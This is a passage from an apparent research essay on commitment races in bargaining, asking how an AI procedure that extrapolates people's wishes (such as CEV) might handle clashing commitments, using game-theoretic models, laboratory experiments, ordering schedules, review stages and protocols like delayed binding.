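Suppose Ben tries to bind himself to taking all 100 units, his commitment holds with probability *q*, and he and Ana would split the units evenly if neither were committed. If his commitment holds, Ana gets nothing whether or not she has committed. If it fails, she gets 50 if she is uncommitted and 100 if she is committed. So she may as well try to commit, and she may as well demand everything, since a smaller demand would be no more likely to hold. If each commitment holds half the time, she expects 37.5 units from trying and 25 from not trying. Ben reasons the same way,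 so both commitments hold and the two clash 25% of the time. If each commitment holds 90% of the time, they clash 81% of the time and each expects 9.5 units, though each could have had 50 if neither had tried.

If Ben's commitment could never fail, Ana would have no reason to match it, because she would get nothing either way. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* adds that such mutual attempts to commit may be unavoidable if the parties can commit only before negotiations begin and their commitments may fail. Those conditions would fit a procedure in which people can rewrite themselves while the AI idealizes them, and only afterwards enter the stage that combines their wishes.

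Dutta objects to the fixed probabilities. In his version, the costs of backing down can take any value in a range, and both players learn them almost exactly before deciding whether to give way. A bigger demand now makes the other player more likely to hold out, because they have less to gain by conceding. This rules out equilibria in which anyone demands everything. If both players face the same uncertain cost, disagreement disappears. If their costs are independent, it disappears when high costs are likely enough, meaning that the chance of exceeding any given level is at least as great as under a uniform distribution.

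Which model is closer to an extrapolation procedure depends on what a commitment is. If Ana rewrites her motives, the change either succeeds or fails, and its chance of success need not depend on whether she is asking for 60 units or 100. She does not later weigh the penalty for giving way. This resembles the 2008 model. If she can still give way and everyone can see the penalty she would face, Dutta's more hopeful results are a closer fit. This comparison is an inference, since neither model is about people who can edit themselves, but it suggests that commitments made by self-modification are more dangerous.

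A clash may also be temporary. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models negotiators whose commitments decay at random. They begin with incompatible demands but agree once one commitment has decayed, so their loss is the delay. The same would be true of idealized people only if the procedure waited and their commitments wore off.

### Fair-minded people can clash too

Everyone in these models wants as much as possible, but people who want only what is fair can do just as badly. In *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs did so because they disagreed about whether the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution was fair. A worked case shows how Ana and Ben could disagree in the same way.

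Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 100 galaxies. Ana wants to leave as many as possible untouched, so she scores one point for each galaxy she gets. Ben wants to fill galaxies with happy people, but 50 galaxies are enough for all his plans, so he scores two points per galaxy up to a maximum of 100 points. Without a deal, both score zero.

On a graph with Ana's score on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical, the best available outcomes form a flat line from (0, 100) to (50, 100), because Ana can get her first 50 galaxies without lowering Ben's score. The line then falls straight to (100, 0), with Ben losing two points for each point Ana gains.

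The Nash solution maximizes (*a* − *d*₁)(*b* − *d*₂), where *a* and *b* are the two parties' scores and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their scores at the disagreement point. Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are both 0, so the product is *a* × *b*. On the sloping part, *b* = 200 − 2*a*, and the product is largest at *a* = 50. Ana then scores 50, Ben scores 100, and each has 50 galaxies.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution uses the maxima *m*₁ and *m*₂, the most that each party could get while the other still gets at least the disagreement outcome. The solution is the best outcome at which (*a* − *d*₁)/(*m*₁ − *d*₁) equals (*b* − *d*₂)/(*m*₂ − *d*₂). Both maxima here are 100, so the two scores must be equal. Setting *a* equal to 200 − 2*a* gives about 66.7 for each, with two thirds of the galaxies going to Ana.

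Ben can say that half the galaxies each is obviously fair, while Ana can say that it's obviously fair for both of them to be equally satisfied. Suppose Ana binds herself to accept no less than 66.7 units of satisfaction, which takes 66.7 galaxies, and Ben binds himself to accept no less than 100 units, which takes 50 galaxies. No deal can meet both demands, because together they require about 117 galaxies and only 100 exist. Ana and Ben therefore lose all 100 galaxies, as they would if their demands exceeded the total by only one.

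This can happen even if neither person is biased in their own favor. If each picked one of the two standards by a fair coin toss, they would still reach the incompatible combination a quarter of the time. Self-interest would make that combination more likely, and it can influence a person's choice between theories of fairness without them noticing.

Principled commitments can also clash more often than opportunistic ones. In chicken, a person who stands firm usually meets somebody who will give way. But suppose that Ana and Ben are dividing the original 100 units, and each commits to demanding whatever they sincerely believe they deserve. Each independently has an 80% chance of believing they deserve 50 units and a 20% chance of believing they deserve 55. They clash if either believes they deserve 55, since the other won't take less than 50. The chance of a clash is therefore 1 − 0.8², or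 36%. If they clashed only when both believed they deserved 55, it would be 4%.

Knowing more economics might not lead an idealized Ana and an idealized Ben to agree, because each could find a respectable theorem to support their side. Tatur proves in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that as the players' power to commit shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches a generalized form of the Nash solution. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* arrives at the Kalai solution, which keeps the parties' gains in a fixed proportion, when the penalty for conceding becomes very large. With equal proportions, the Kalai solution would give Ana and Ben 66.7 each in the galaxy case.

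### From two people to a hundred

Suppose the procedure has to decide one question for a hundred people, such as whether anyone may settle other galaxies, and that a clash occurs if any of their 4,950 pairs stand firm on different answers. If each person independently has a 5% chance of being firm, there is about a 0.6% chance that nobody is firm and a 3.1% chance that exactly one person is. That leaves a 96% chance of a clash. To bring it below 1%, each person's chance of being firm would have to fall to about 0.15%.

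The calculation treats the 5% as fixed, but people who thought about each other would adjust. We can use the payoffs from the game of chicken to measure how satisfied each person is with the answer. If only one person stands firm, she gets 70 and everyone else gets 30. If nobody stands firm, they compromise and each get 50. If two or more stand firm, everyone gets nothing. With *n* people, in the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, each stands firm with probability 2/(3*n* − 1).

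| Number of people | Clash if each is firm 5% of the time | Clash if each adjusts to the others |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 16% |
| 10 | 9% | 15% |
| 100 | 96% | 14% |

In a group of a hundred, people who adjust stand firm less than 1% of the time, and the chance of a clash is slightly lower than it was for Ana and Ben alone. Each person expects about 36 units of satisfaction, compared with 42 for two people, because there are more people they may have to yield to. The 96% figure applies to people who stand firm on principle, or who badly misjudge how many others will. Someone who knew that the other 99 were each firm 5% of the time would see that standing firm almost never helps, because the chance that nobody else will stand firm is about 0.6%.

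Whether people's dispositions are independent matters at least as much. Suppose each of the hundred people is firm 5% of the time. If they are always all firm or all not, the chance of a clash is 5%. If exactly five of them are firm every time, chosen at random, a clash is certain. One computation idealizes all these people, so their dispositions probably all depend on it. Suppose it is equally likely to produce mild people, each firm 0.1% of the time, or stubborn people, each firm 9.9% of the time. The average is still 5%, but the chance of a clash is now about 50%, nearly all of it from the stubborn case. The designer's uncertainty is then mostly about the method of idealization, and including more people does not reduce it.

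The assumption that any two firm people are enough to cause a clash also fails for some disputes. If a hundred people are dividing a hundred units, two of them can each demand six units and get them, provided the rest accept a little less. Demands of this size would exceed the total only if at least 17 people made them. If each person has a 5% chance of being firm, that would happen in fewer than one in ten thousand runs. The high estimate applies to questions that need a single answer, and to procedures that let a small group block one.

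Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, examine that blocking power. In each round of their model, every player can declare a share below which they will reject any proposal. Each declaration holds with the same probability, independently of the others. A randomly chosen player then proposes a division, and the others vote. If the vote fails, another round follows, and the delay makes the prize worth less.

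When agreement has to be unanimous, there is always an equilibrium with inefficient delay. In the worst one, everybody demands so much that a deal can pass only if at most one of the voters' declarations holds. With ten players and declarations that hold half the time, the chance of a deal is about 2% per round. Players in the model can keep trying, but a procedure that stopped after one round would end without a deal about 98% of the time.

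There may also be an equilibrium without delay, in which people make moderate, compatible demands. With *n* players, it exists only if declarations hold with probability at least (1/2)^(1/(*n* − 2)), which is 50% for three players, 92% for ten and 99.3% for a hundred. This is because, when someone's declaration fails, the proposer can give that person less and keep the difference. Another voter who foresees this can raise their own demand to capture the difference, and gains by doing so if at least one of the remaining declarations is more likely than not to fail. A failure is more likely when there are more people, so in a large group everyone stays moderate only if commitments are nearly certain to hold.

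Miettinen and Vanberg find no equilibrium with delay under any rule short of unanimity, even one that requires all but one player to agree. A proposer can leave out anyone who asks for too much, so people lower their demands to avoid being excluded. A procedure like CEV, which is meant to find broad agreement, resembles this case as long as no small group can veto the verdict. But the model omits, by design, the harm to those who are outvoted. Ninety-nine people may settle quickly because they can disregard the hundredth, who may have the most at stake.

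### What people do in the laboratory

Chlaß and Miettinen divided 288 students in Jena equally among three versions of a game about splitting €12. In the version closest to Ana and Ben's situation, both players simultaneously chose the least they would accept, in whole euros, and could not change it. The proposer then suggested a division within those limits, which the responder could accept or refuse. If the limits were incompatible or the responder refused, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. Each session lasted 16 rounds, with a new opponent each round.

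Chlaß and Miettinen narrowed the standard theory to a single prediction, that the responder would claim €10 and the proposer would not commit. Nobody claimed €10. By the last rounds, almost all players in both roles committed to €5 or €6, and incompatible commitments had virtually disappeared. Visible commitments then made agreement about 26 percentage points more likely than in a version without them.

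Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities explain this better than the other accounts they consider. Idealized people who kept those concerns might also be more moderate than the models predict. But twelve euros have an obvious even split, unlike the galaxies. The players also needed practice. Their agreement rate rose by about two percentage points a round on average, so it must have been much lower at the start, which is the relevant part for a procedure that runs once. The players also couldn't race, because the experiment made them commit at the same moment.

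Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which responders chose both a minimum and how much it would cost them to abandon it. Some learned of the proposer's commitment before making their own and others did not, but both groups made similar commitments. This suggests that people don't always soften their demands when they can see a clash coming, and the lower clash rates for large groups depend on their doing so. Idealized people would probably understand the danger better than these responders, but they would still have to act on it, and someone who stands firm on principle may knowingly accept the danger.

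## Choose the order in which people are idealized

The schedule on which an extrapolation procedure idealizes people can determine who gets what. The AI could idealize people one after another and let each see how the earlier ones turned out. It could idealize everybody at once, or let them all grow up together as one society. It could also work in stages, with a smaller group checking the result. A commitment race could start in a different way under each schedule.

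### One after another, with results visible

If the AI idealizes Ana first and shows Ben what she has committed to, she gets 70 units and he gets 30. If it starts with Ben, the shares are reversed. The order alone shifts 40 units from one person to the other. All 100 units are distributed either way, so the verdict can be mistaken for an agreement.

A designer can look for this effect by running the procedure again in another order and comparing the verdicts. For Ana and Ben, this swap test takes only two runs. A hundred people have far too many orders to try them all, but across one order and its reverse, each member of every pair comes before the other once. Several random orders, each with its reverse, would show whether people near the front tend to get more. The designer should also repeat some runs in the same order to learn how much the verdict varies by chance.

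A failed swap test is more informative than a passed one. The two verdicts might match only because Ana and Ben clash in both orders, which makes both verdicts zero. Ben might also get 70 in both orders, which shows that the order doesn't matter but not that the procedure treats him and Ana alike.

### Drawing the order by lot

If somebody has to go first, the AI can toss a fair coin to decide who. It tells both people the result, and the winner demands 70 while the loser takes 30. Neither has a reason to disobey, because the winner would get only 50 by yielding and the loser would get nothing by also demanding 70. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random device gives each player a signal and nobody gains by ignoring their signal if the others follow theirs.

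| Schedule | Ana expects | Ben expects | Chance of a clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana first, Ben sees | 70 | 30 | 0% |
| Ben first, Ana sees | 30 | 70 | 0% |
| Both at once, in the symmetric equilibrium | 42 | 42 | 16% |
| Order drawn by lot, result public | 50 | 50 | 0% |

The 50 is an average, and one of them still ends up with 30. The AI can do a little better by drawing instructions at random and giving them privately. With probability 3/7 it tells both people to yield, and with probability 2/7 each it tells only Ana or only Ben to stand firm. Someone told to yield then thinks there is a 60% chance that the other person was told the same. Obeying and disobeying both give that person 42 units on average, so disobeying gains them nothing. If both obey, they split the units evenly in about 43% of runs and never clash. A real design would use slightly fewer even splits, to give people a reason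 to obey, and it would fail if they could work out each other's instructions.

With more people, a public draw can be worse than no draw. When the hundred people must settle a single question and only one stands firm, that person gets 70 units of satisfaction and everyone else gets 30. A lottery that always names one person to stand firm therefore gives an average of 30.4. That is less than the 36 they would expect in the equilibrium without a lottery, because without one, sometimes nobody stands firm and everyone gets 50. A private draw that names nobody in just under 60% of runs raises the average to about 42.

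These lotteries all fail if people can bind themselves before the draw, because the race then moves to the time before the draw. Ana might bind herself to stand firm whatever the coin shows. If Ben follows the coin, she gets 70 when he loses the toss and nothing when he wins, for an average of 35, so she would have done better to follow it too. But if he learns what she has done and gives way even when he has won the toss, she always gets 70. Binding early is better for her than following the coin if the chance that he would learn of it and give way is above 3/7, or about 43%. If both of them bind early, both get nothing.

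Tossing the coin early may not help, because an updateless Ana who has just lost the toss can still follow the policy that looked best before it. If she had expected Ben to give way, that policy may be to stand firm whatever the result. In the discussion under the forum post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, its author suspects that updateless agents would do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they would miscoordinate more. For example, knowing the result of a coin toss would let two people coordinate, but an updateless person may decline to use it.

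The coin toss also has to be unpredictable to the people whose order it decides. Most computers calculate "random" numbers from a starting value, and an idealized person who knew that value could repeat the calculation. Anyone who foresaw losing would have a reason to make a binding commitment first.

### All at once, or in sequence with results hidden

If the designer idealizes everyone at once, they don't put anyone first, but Ana and Ben still face the 16% chance of a clash shown in the table. In practice, a computer might idealize Ana first and then Ben, without showing him her result. Standard game theory treats this the same as idealizing them at once, because Ben can't respond to a move he can't see.

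Real people don't always behave that way. In *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and “Weak Link” Coordination Games*, Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004) had players move in a known order without seeing earlier moves. In one game, players divided money, and in the other, a group's earnings depended on its least hard-working member. Knowing the order changed behavior slightly in both games. The researchers attribute this to "virtual observability", which means that the later player acts as if the earlier move were visible and the earlier player takes advantage of this.

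Li (2007), in *Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?*, doubts that timing was responsible. Weber and his coauthors had kept the same groups together and told them the results of each round, so a first mover could build a record for the others to follow. Li found the same effect among students in Shanghai who stayed in fixed groups of three. Those who moved in sequence chose effort about one level higher, on a scale of seven, than those who moved together. When Li reshuffled nine students after every round, average effort began at 3.3 and fell to about 1.2 by the last three rounds. The effect was just as large in another version with fixed groups, where the players chose at the same time and were only labeled "first", "second" and "last". However, Li did not repeat the bargaining game, and everyone in the effort game prefers the same outcome, whereas Ana and Ben do not.

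When people prefer different outcomes, an announced order can matter just because it suggests who should yield. Li mentions this as a reason such games are poor tests of timing. The effect could be useful to a designer, since announcing "Ana is first" might settle who yields, as a coin toss would, even if Ben never sees what she did. But people would have to accept the suggestion, and the designer would have to justify putting Ana first.

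Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2006), in *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining*, studied bargaining in which the second player sees the first player's move only some of the time. Sixty participants in Berlin, mostly students, played 60 rounds in changing pairs, dividing 100 units in each round. The first player made a demand, knowing only the chance that the second player would see it. A second player who saw the demand could accept or refuse it. One who did not see it made their own demand, and both players got nothing if the two demands totalled more than 100.

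| Chance that the first demand is seen | Average first demand | Average second demand, first unseen | Clashes when unseen | Refusals when seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58.6 | 44.9 | 43% | 22% |
| 70% | 55.7 | 47.8 | 38% | 11% |
| 30% | 50.5 | 49.0 | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 50.3 | 49.5 | 7% | 0% |

Second players who had not seen the first demand still asked for less when they had been likely to see it, but they did not lower their demands enough, and many pairs clashed. The 43% comes from only 49 cases, but the 38% comes from 134. Across seen and unseen demands, 24% of pairs got nothing when the first demand had a 90% chance of being seen, compared with 4% when it had a 30% chance.

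When the first player's demand was likely to stay hidden, both players asked for about half, so the order hardly mattered. Demands clashed mainly when first players expected theirs to be seen and asked for more, and second players either refused to give way or had not seen the demand. A procedure that idealizes people in sequence and leaks some of the results could lead to similar clashes.

Idealized people might differ from the students in both directions. Fischer and colleagues use a standard rule for choosing between equilibria to predict that, if players are selfish and the first player's demand has a chance *w* of being seen, the first player demands 100/(2 − *w*). At 90% that is about 91 units, and the second player asks for the other 9. The students stayed much closer to an even split. But idealized people may also be able to work out a hidden move by thinking, in which case hiding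 it would have little effect.

### Why the running order may not settle who goes first

Ben can come first in the logical order even if the computer runs him last, provided Ana can predict his demand. She is most likely to manage this if he is simple and stubborn, since a demand like "seventy or nothing" is easy to predict. Ana's long deliberation may be impossible to predict without repeating most of it, but Ben doesn't need to predict it because his demand doesn't depend on hers. He gets 70 in either running order, so the procedure passes the swap test.

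Ben gains from being predictable only if he is also stubborn. If everyone can foresee that he will give way, he gets 30. But if he is predictably stubborn, a person who deliberates carefully and adapts to what she finds could lose 40 units to him, even if he has hardly reflected. That is a strange result for a procedure meant to find out what people would want after reflection. It also gives Ben a reason to stay simple, or to make himself simple again.

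Game theory usually models players as taking turns acting on a situation from outside it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this assumption in traditional models of rational action, where the agent is cleanly separate from its environment and does not need to reason about itself. An idealized Ana is not separate in this way, because her environment includes a Ben who is reasoning about her, so what she would do can affect him before she acts.

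*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (abramdemski, 2018) uses the phrase "logical time" for this kind of ordering. It argues that even a game people play once can be treated as a repeated one, because they can reason about imaginary plays of it. A commenter on the post points out that agents may have neither the ability nor the incentive to imagine the same series of games, and asks when they would come to use compatible notions of logical time. This matters for Ana and Ben because, if each reasons as though the other will respond, both take the first place and stand firm, with no clock in the computer to correct them.

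It may also be impossible for anyone to go first. The forum post *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* argues that how information flows often matters more than chronological order. It considers games in which each player delegates the decision to a program that can read the other programs' source code when it runs. Two such programs may each try to make their choice depend on the other's. If idealized people could read one another this well, Ana's demand might depend on Ben's while his depended on hers, and the designer would need a rule for ending the loop. If the rule lets whoever gives up predicting announce a demand, Ana and Ben would compete to stop thinking first.

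The swap test cannot detect any of this, because it changes only the running order. A designer could instead change one person and see how the other responds. For example, the designer could replace Ben with a version who would settle for 50, rerun Ana unchanged, and check whether her demand changes. The designer could then repeat the test with the roles reversed.

| Changing Ben moves Ana's demand | Changing Ana moves Ben's demand | Likely logical order |
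|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Ben first |
| No | Yes | Ana first |
| Yes | Yes | Neither, since each depends on the other |
| No | No | Neither, and their demands may clash |

The designer has to change how Ben decides. If the designer only overwrites Ben's final answer, an Ana who predicts him from his character will make the same prediction as before. The results also hold only for the changes the designer tried. Ana might ignore the difference between a Ben who wants 70 and one who wants 50, but adapt to one who wants 90.

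### Idealizing people to different depths

Ana may have thought for a thousand years by the time Ben has thought for ten. She can then probably predict him better than he can predict her, so she treats his demand as fixed and responds to it. Her extra wisdom therefore makes her the second mover, unless she has used it to become someone who doesn't adapt to other people's demands.

The obvious remedy is to idealize everyone to the same depth, which could mean giving each person ten years of thought, giving each the same amount of computing, or taking each the same distance from their original self. These rules differ because Ben might change more in one year than Ana does in twenty. Running each person until their views settle sounds more respectful, but it lets Ben finish first if his views settle early.

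Letting people choose when to stop is even more dangerous, because stopping becomes a commitment. In a simple model, Ana and Ben take turns deciding whether to stop or reflect for another round, and each round makes what they will divide *g* times as valuable. Whoever stops first takes 70% and the other gets 30%, but if neither has stopped by a known final round, they split it evenly. The person with the last chance to stop can take 70% of the current value or continue and get 50% of *g* times that value, so they continue only if *g* is above 1.4. In that case, both reflect to the end. Otherwise, the last person would stop, so the person before them would stop first to avoid being left with 30%, and so on back to the first turn, which means they don't reflect at all.

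A round of reflection that added 20% would therefore never take place. Ten such rounds would have turned 100 units into about 619, or about 310 for each person. Instead, one person takes 70, the other takes 30, and the procedure ends before either has learned anything. The designer can avoid this by fixing the number of rounds beforehand and giving no advantage to anyone who settles early.

Some of the rules in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* could make stopping early more attractive. Yudkowsky suggests that as an extrapolated wish gets further from the present person, its power to make something happen should fade faster than its power to prevent something. This is a sensible precaution against acting on wishes that nobody alive understands, but someone who wants a positive result, such as galaxies full of happy people, would then keep more influence by reflecting less. Later in the essay,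 he moves these rules out of the proposal's required core, so a designer would have to add them deliberately and could then prevent people from choosing how far their own wishes are extrapolated.

The designer can also choose the order of steps within one person's idealization. Yudkowsky would have the procedure first determine whether Fred, his example of a person with confused wishes, wants a given desire to count, and then determine what kind of AI Fred wants. This could help if Ben dislikes his own urge to hold out, because the AI can then exclude the urge before any bargaining begins. It would not help if Ben approves of the urge because it wins him units. The designer would want Ben's answer before Ben realizes that it does, which may be hard to arrange because the procedure is increasing his knowledge.

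### Growing up as one society

When the AI idealizes people together, there is no order of idealization to reverse, and whoever commits first does so during their shared life. But the computer still has to update people in some sequence within each small step of that life, and a designer might worry that this sequence determines who wins.

*A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (Caruana and Einav, 2008) gives some reason to think that the order need not matter. In its model, players announce what they intend to do at a fixed deadline. They can change their minds as often as they like, but each change lowers their payoff, and the loss grows as the deadline approaches until no change is worth making. Each player therefore becomes committed gradually, and nobody is assigned the first move. For two players, the outcome almost never depends on the exact order and timing of their moves, provided that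 both can revise often enough.

The exception is a game in which the two players are perfectly alike, as Ana and Ben are. If both are standing firm, each would gain 30 by yielding, so both become locked in when the cost of changing reaches 30. The outcome then depends on who has the last chance to yield. If Ben instead values his share at 31 when he yields, Ana is locked in when the cost reaches 30, but he would still gain by yielding. He foresees this and yields from the start, so she gets 70 whatever the order of updates.

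The outcome doesn't depend on the order, but it is unfair to Ben, who loses 40 units because giving way would have been slightly better for him than for her. The procedure again passes the swap test, this time because the advantage comes from a small difference between the people. A designer who adopts rising costs should therefore also run the procedure with slightly altered payoffs, to check whether changing a payoff by one unit can change someone's outcome by 40.

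Rising switching costs can also lead to waste. In one of Caruana and Einav's examples, one action is better for a player whatever his opponent does, but he starts with the other and switches only once the opponent is locked into the response he wants. The late switch reduces his payoff from 13 to 6, but playing the better action throughout would have earned him only 1. Someone in an idealized society might similarly hold a position for years without believing in it.

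With more than two players, order can matter again, however often they revise their plans. If two people are both about to change their plans, and a third would like one change and dislike the other, her own choice depends on which of them acts next. Caruana and Einav expect that order won't matter in some kinds of many-player games, including bargaining, and cite a bargaining model with a unique outcome that doesn't depend on it. This may not hold for an extrapolation of millions of people, but it could be tested by rerunning the society with different update sequences and shorter steps. The results also assume a known deadline and steadily rising costs of changing plans. If idealized people can rewrite their motives completely in their first hour together, they can commit before those costs start to rise.

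### A first verdict and then a check

The last schedule assigns people to stages, and Arbital describes one version as an answer to a worry. Suppose 90% of people, even after a sound extrapolation, would accept a world in which they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. The AI's builders might reasonably regret handing over the decision. But if they inspected the result and overruled whatever they disliked, they would be running the world themselves.

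The first stage extrapolates everyone on Earth and produces a joint verdict. The second extrapolates only the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and lets them vote yes or no on the verdict but not amend it. If they vote yes, the AI carries it out.

If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again but discards any way of deciding that, given unchecked power, would not involve extrapolating other people's wishes or caring about their welfare. The defense of this filter is that someone who thinks it acceptable to act unilaterally has no grounds to complain when others do it to them. The contributors then vote on this fallback verdict. If they reject it, the AI shuts down safely, and people either rethink or follow a plan they had agreed on in advance.

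The check does little about races, since it comes after the idealized people have dealt with one another. The contributors could reject a verdict that left the 100 units unused, but they cannot repair it, and the fallback starts again with most of the same people. The filter would probably remove a bully who cares about nobody, but it would keep the Ana who demands two thirds of the galaxies because she sincerely thinks equal satisfaction is fair, and the Ben who insists on half. They could clash in the second extrapolation as they did in the first.

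### Deleting the worry about being checked

In the first stage, the AI deletes any worry that the extrapolated people have about being checked. According to Arbital, this prevents the check from having a "UDT influence" on the extrapolation and on the actual future. UDT is updateless decision theory, the best-known account of updateless choice. The concern is that people in the first stage would foresee the later vote and adapt to it.

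Suppose, for example, that everyone's verdict would put 80 of the 100 units to a use that the contributors dislike if the contributors had no power to reject it. The contributors would reject anything above 60, and the fallback after a rejection would put only 40 to that use. If the people in the first stage know this, they settle on 60, so their decision depends on how the contributors would vote later. The contributors have then moved 20 units without voting against anything, though they were supposed to have only a yes-or-no vote.

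If the contributors know that the others will adapt, they can also gain by becoming people who reject anything above 45, since 45 is still better for the others than the fallback. The stages would then be a game of chicken between the contributors and everyone else. To prevent this, the scheme also removes some strategic thinking from the contributors. They may vote no only if they judge the verdict too horrible to allow, not because they would prefer the fallback or hope for a better result after a shutdown.

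The deletion is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal. CEV is defined by what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, and the AI knows that there will be a vote. If the AI deletes only the belief, Ana could infer the vote from what else she knows about the project. If it deletes the motive and leaves the belief, she knows that a rejected verdict achieves nothing, and she cares what the verdict achieves, but she must not connect the two thoughts. In a simple model with an explicit list of payoffs, the designer can make the change precisely by computing her choice as if the verdict were final, but a human mind has no such list. Ana may also have a lifelong habit of not asking for things that a decent stranger would refuse, and it isn't obvious whether that habit is a worry about being checked or part of her decency.

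A designer can at least test whether a deletion has worked by having the AI run the first stage twice, once with strict contributors in the second stage and once with lenient ones. If the first-stage verdict changes, people are still adapting to the check. If it doesn't, the deletion may have worked, but it may also have removed something else that mattered. To help detect such a loss, the designer can compare the verdict with one from a procedure that never had a second stage.

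Arbital applies the deletion only to the check. If it were extended to rivals, nobody would worry about or adjust to anyone else's commitments, so committing first would gain nothing. But the designer would then have to decide how to treat demands. If Ana and Ben both reason as though nobody else had a claim, each may ask for all 100 units. This does no harm if the procedure treats the requests as information about what they want and finds a compromise itself, but the requests are certain to clash if it treats them as binding.

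The deletion would also have to preserve Ana's concern for Ben while removing her interest in his tactics. She could know what he wants and give it weight, but she could not know what he will refuse to accept. Yudkowsky wanted people to grow up together partly because he thought the company of others makes them kinder, and much of being in company is learning what others will tolerate. A deletion broad enough to stop the race might also remove some of that kindness.

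An incomplete deletion could be worse than none. Suppose it works on Ben but fails on Ana. Ben settles on 70 without considering what Ana will do. Ana still notices his choice, and takes 30 to avoid losing everything. By editing Ben, the AI has made him the stubborn party, so he in effect commits first, whatever order the designer chooses.

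## Choose what each party may learn and when it may bind itself

No schedule can prevent a race if Ana and Ben can predict each other and bind themselves whenever they like. The designer can restrict either ability. The AI could hide people from one another, delay when commitments take effect, accept only commitments that respond to the other person's, or let people agree to general constraints before making specific demands. Each restriction removes a reason to hurry, but people may find ways around it.

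### Hide people from one another

The simplest restriction is to idealize Ana alone and tell her nothing about Ben. She can still learn physics, history and moral philosophy, and a lot about herself. Ben can't influence her by committing early, because she will never find out what he has committed to. If he knows this, he has no reason to hurry.

Ana may still gamble, because she knows what people are like in general. If she knows that 30% of people stand firm no matter what and that the rest would yield, her best choice is to stand firm, and 30% of the time both get nothing. She would avoid those clashes if she could see which kind of person Ben is. Hiding people from each other is therefore safer when the AI only collects their wishes than when it asks them for binding demands.

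In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about psychology and economics, but not their own social position, talents or idea of a good life. They can't bargain for their own advantage because they don't know what it is. Since they all have the same information and reason in the same way, Rawls thought that one person's deliberation could stand for everyone's.

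Suppose Ana doesn't know whether she is Ana or Ben and thinks each is equally likely. A rule that gives Ana 70 units and Ben 30 is worth 50 to her, the same as an even split, while a clash is worth nothing, so she no longer has any reason to risk one. But even behind this veil, she may not know which division to choose. In the galaxy example, if the two people's scores are comparable, giving each person 50 galaxies produces the highest average score, while giving Ana about 67 and Ben 33 makes the lower score as high as possible. The economist John Harsanyi argued for maximizing the average, and Rawls for protecting the worst-off. Ana and Ben fought over these same two divisions before, and they might still disagree about them behind the veil, though no longer out of self-interest.

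A full veil would also defeat the purpose of extrapolating anyone. If Ana doesn't know that she wants galaxies left untouched, the AI can't learn it from her. A designer could use the veil only to choose the rule that combines people's wishes, and idealize Ana with her own values to find out what she wants.

Even the milder restriction, hiding Ben from Ana, seems to contradict the definition of CEV, which asks what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, including a great deal about Ben. A designer might reply that extra knowledge is supposed to correct wishes that rest on mistakes. If Ana cares about Ben, learning what he needs could change what she wants for him, whereas she would use knowledge of what he will refuse mainly to work out how much she can get. The AI could therefore tell her what he needs and withhold what he will refuse.

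This distinction is an interpretation of CEV, and it isn't always clear. If Ana learns that Ben would be heartbroken to receive less than half, she also learns that he is likely to refuse it. Or she may work this out from what she knows about people with his history.

Changing how Ben decides and rerunning Ana also detects such leaks, because her demand should now stay the same. The designer can also change the share of stubborn people in the population she learns about. If she stands firm when the share is 30% and yields when it is 50%, she is using the statistics to gamble on whether Ben is stubborn.

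### Delay the moment of binding

The AI could instead forbid people to bind themselves. But that would rule out promises as well as threats, and people may need promises to reach an agreement. It would also miss people who are bound without having done anything, as Ben would be if he has always been stubborn. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* treats even the resolution to decide updatelessly as a commitment, so a thorough ban would have to regulate how people make decisions.

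A narrower ban might prevent threats and still allow promises. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a forum post about how AIs might make their commitments believable, notes that doing so often takes some cooperation from the other side. A kidnapper can't hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages, and a target who suspects a threat can refuse to take part in verifying it. So the AI could refuse to verify a commitment unless both people ask. But the post also notes that crude automatic mechanisms suit destructive threats well. Ana doesn't need Ben's cooperation if she erases her own ability to relent and he can see that she has done it.

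The boomerang protocol, a proposal for AI agents that responds to Kokotajlo's post, postpones binding commitments rather than forbidding them. It is named after a version of the game of chicken in which a steering wheel thrown out of the window comes back once, and the driver can catch it. It has three basic rules.

1. A person publishes a commitment on a shared system, which records the time. The commitment takes hold only after a fixed delay, which nobody can shorten.
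2. During the delay, the person decides whether to confirm or withdraw the commitment. They submit the decision in sealed form and reveal it after the delay ends. Anyone who learns the decision early gains the power to cancel the commitment, which discourages people from showing it to an opponent.
3. A decision may depend on someone else's decision only if the other person's delay ends first.

Suppose the delay is 60 minutes. Ana publishes a demand for 70 units at minute 1. Ben hasn't seen it yet and publishes the same demand at minute 2. Without the protocol, both would get nothing. With it, Ana's demand becomes binding at minute 61 and Ben's at minute 62, and both can see that hers comes first. Only Ben may make his decision depend on the other's. The table shows what he gets, assuming they split the units evenly if both withdraw.

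| Ben's sealed decision | If Ana confirms | If Ana withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | 0 | 70 |
| Withdraw | 30 | 50 |
| Withdraw only if Ana confirms | 30 | 70 |

Ben can't do better than the last row, whatever Ana does. If she expects him to choose it, she confirms, so she gets 70 and he gets 30. He could still confirm unconditionally in the hope that she will withdraw, but withdrawing is better for her only if she thinks the chance that he will confirm unconditionally is above 4/7, or about 57%.

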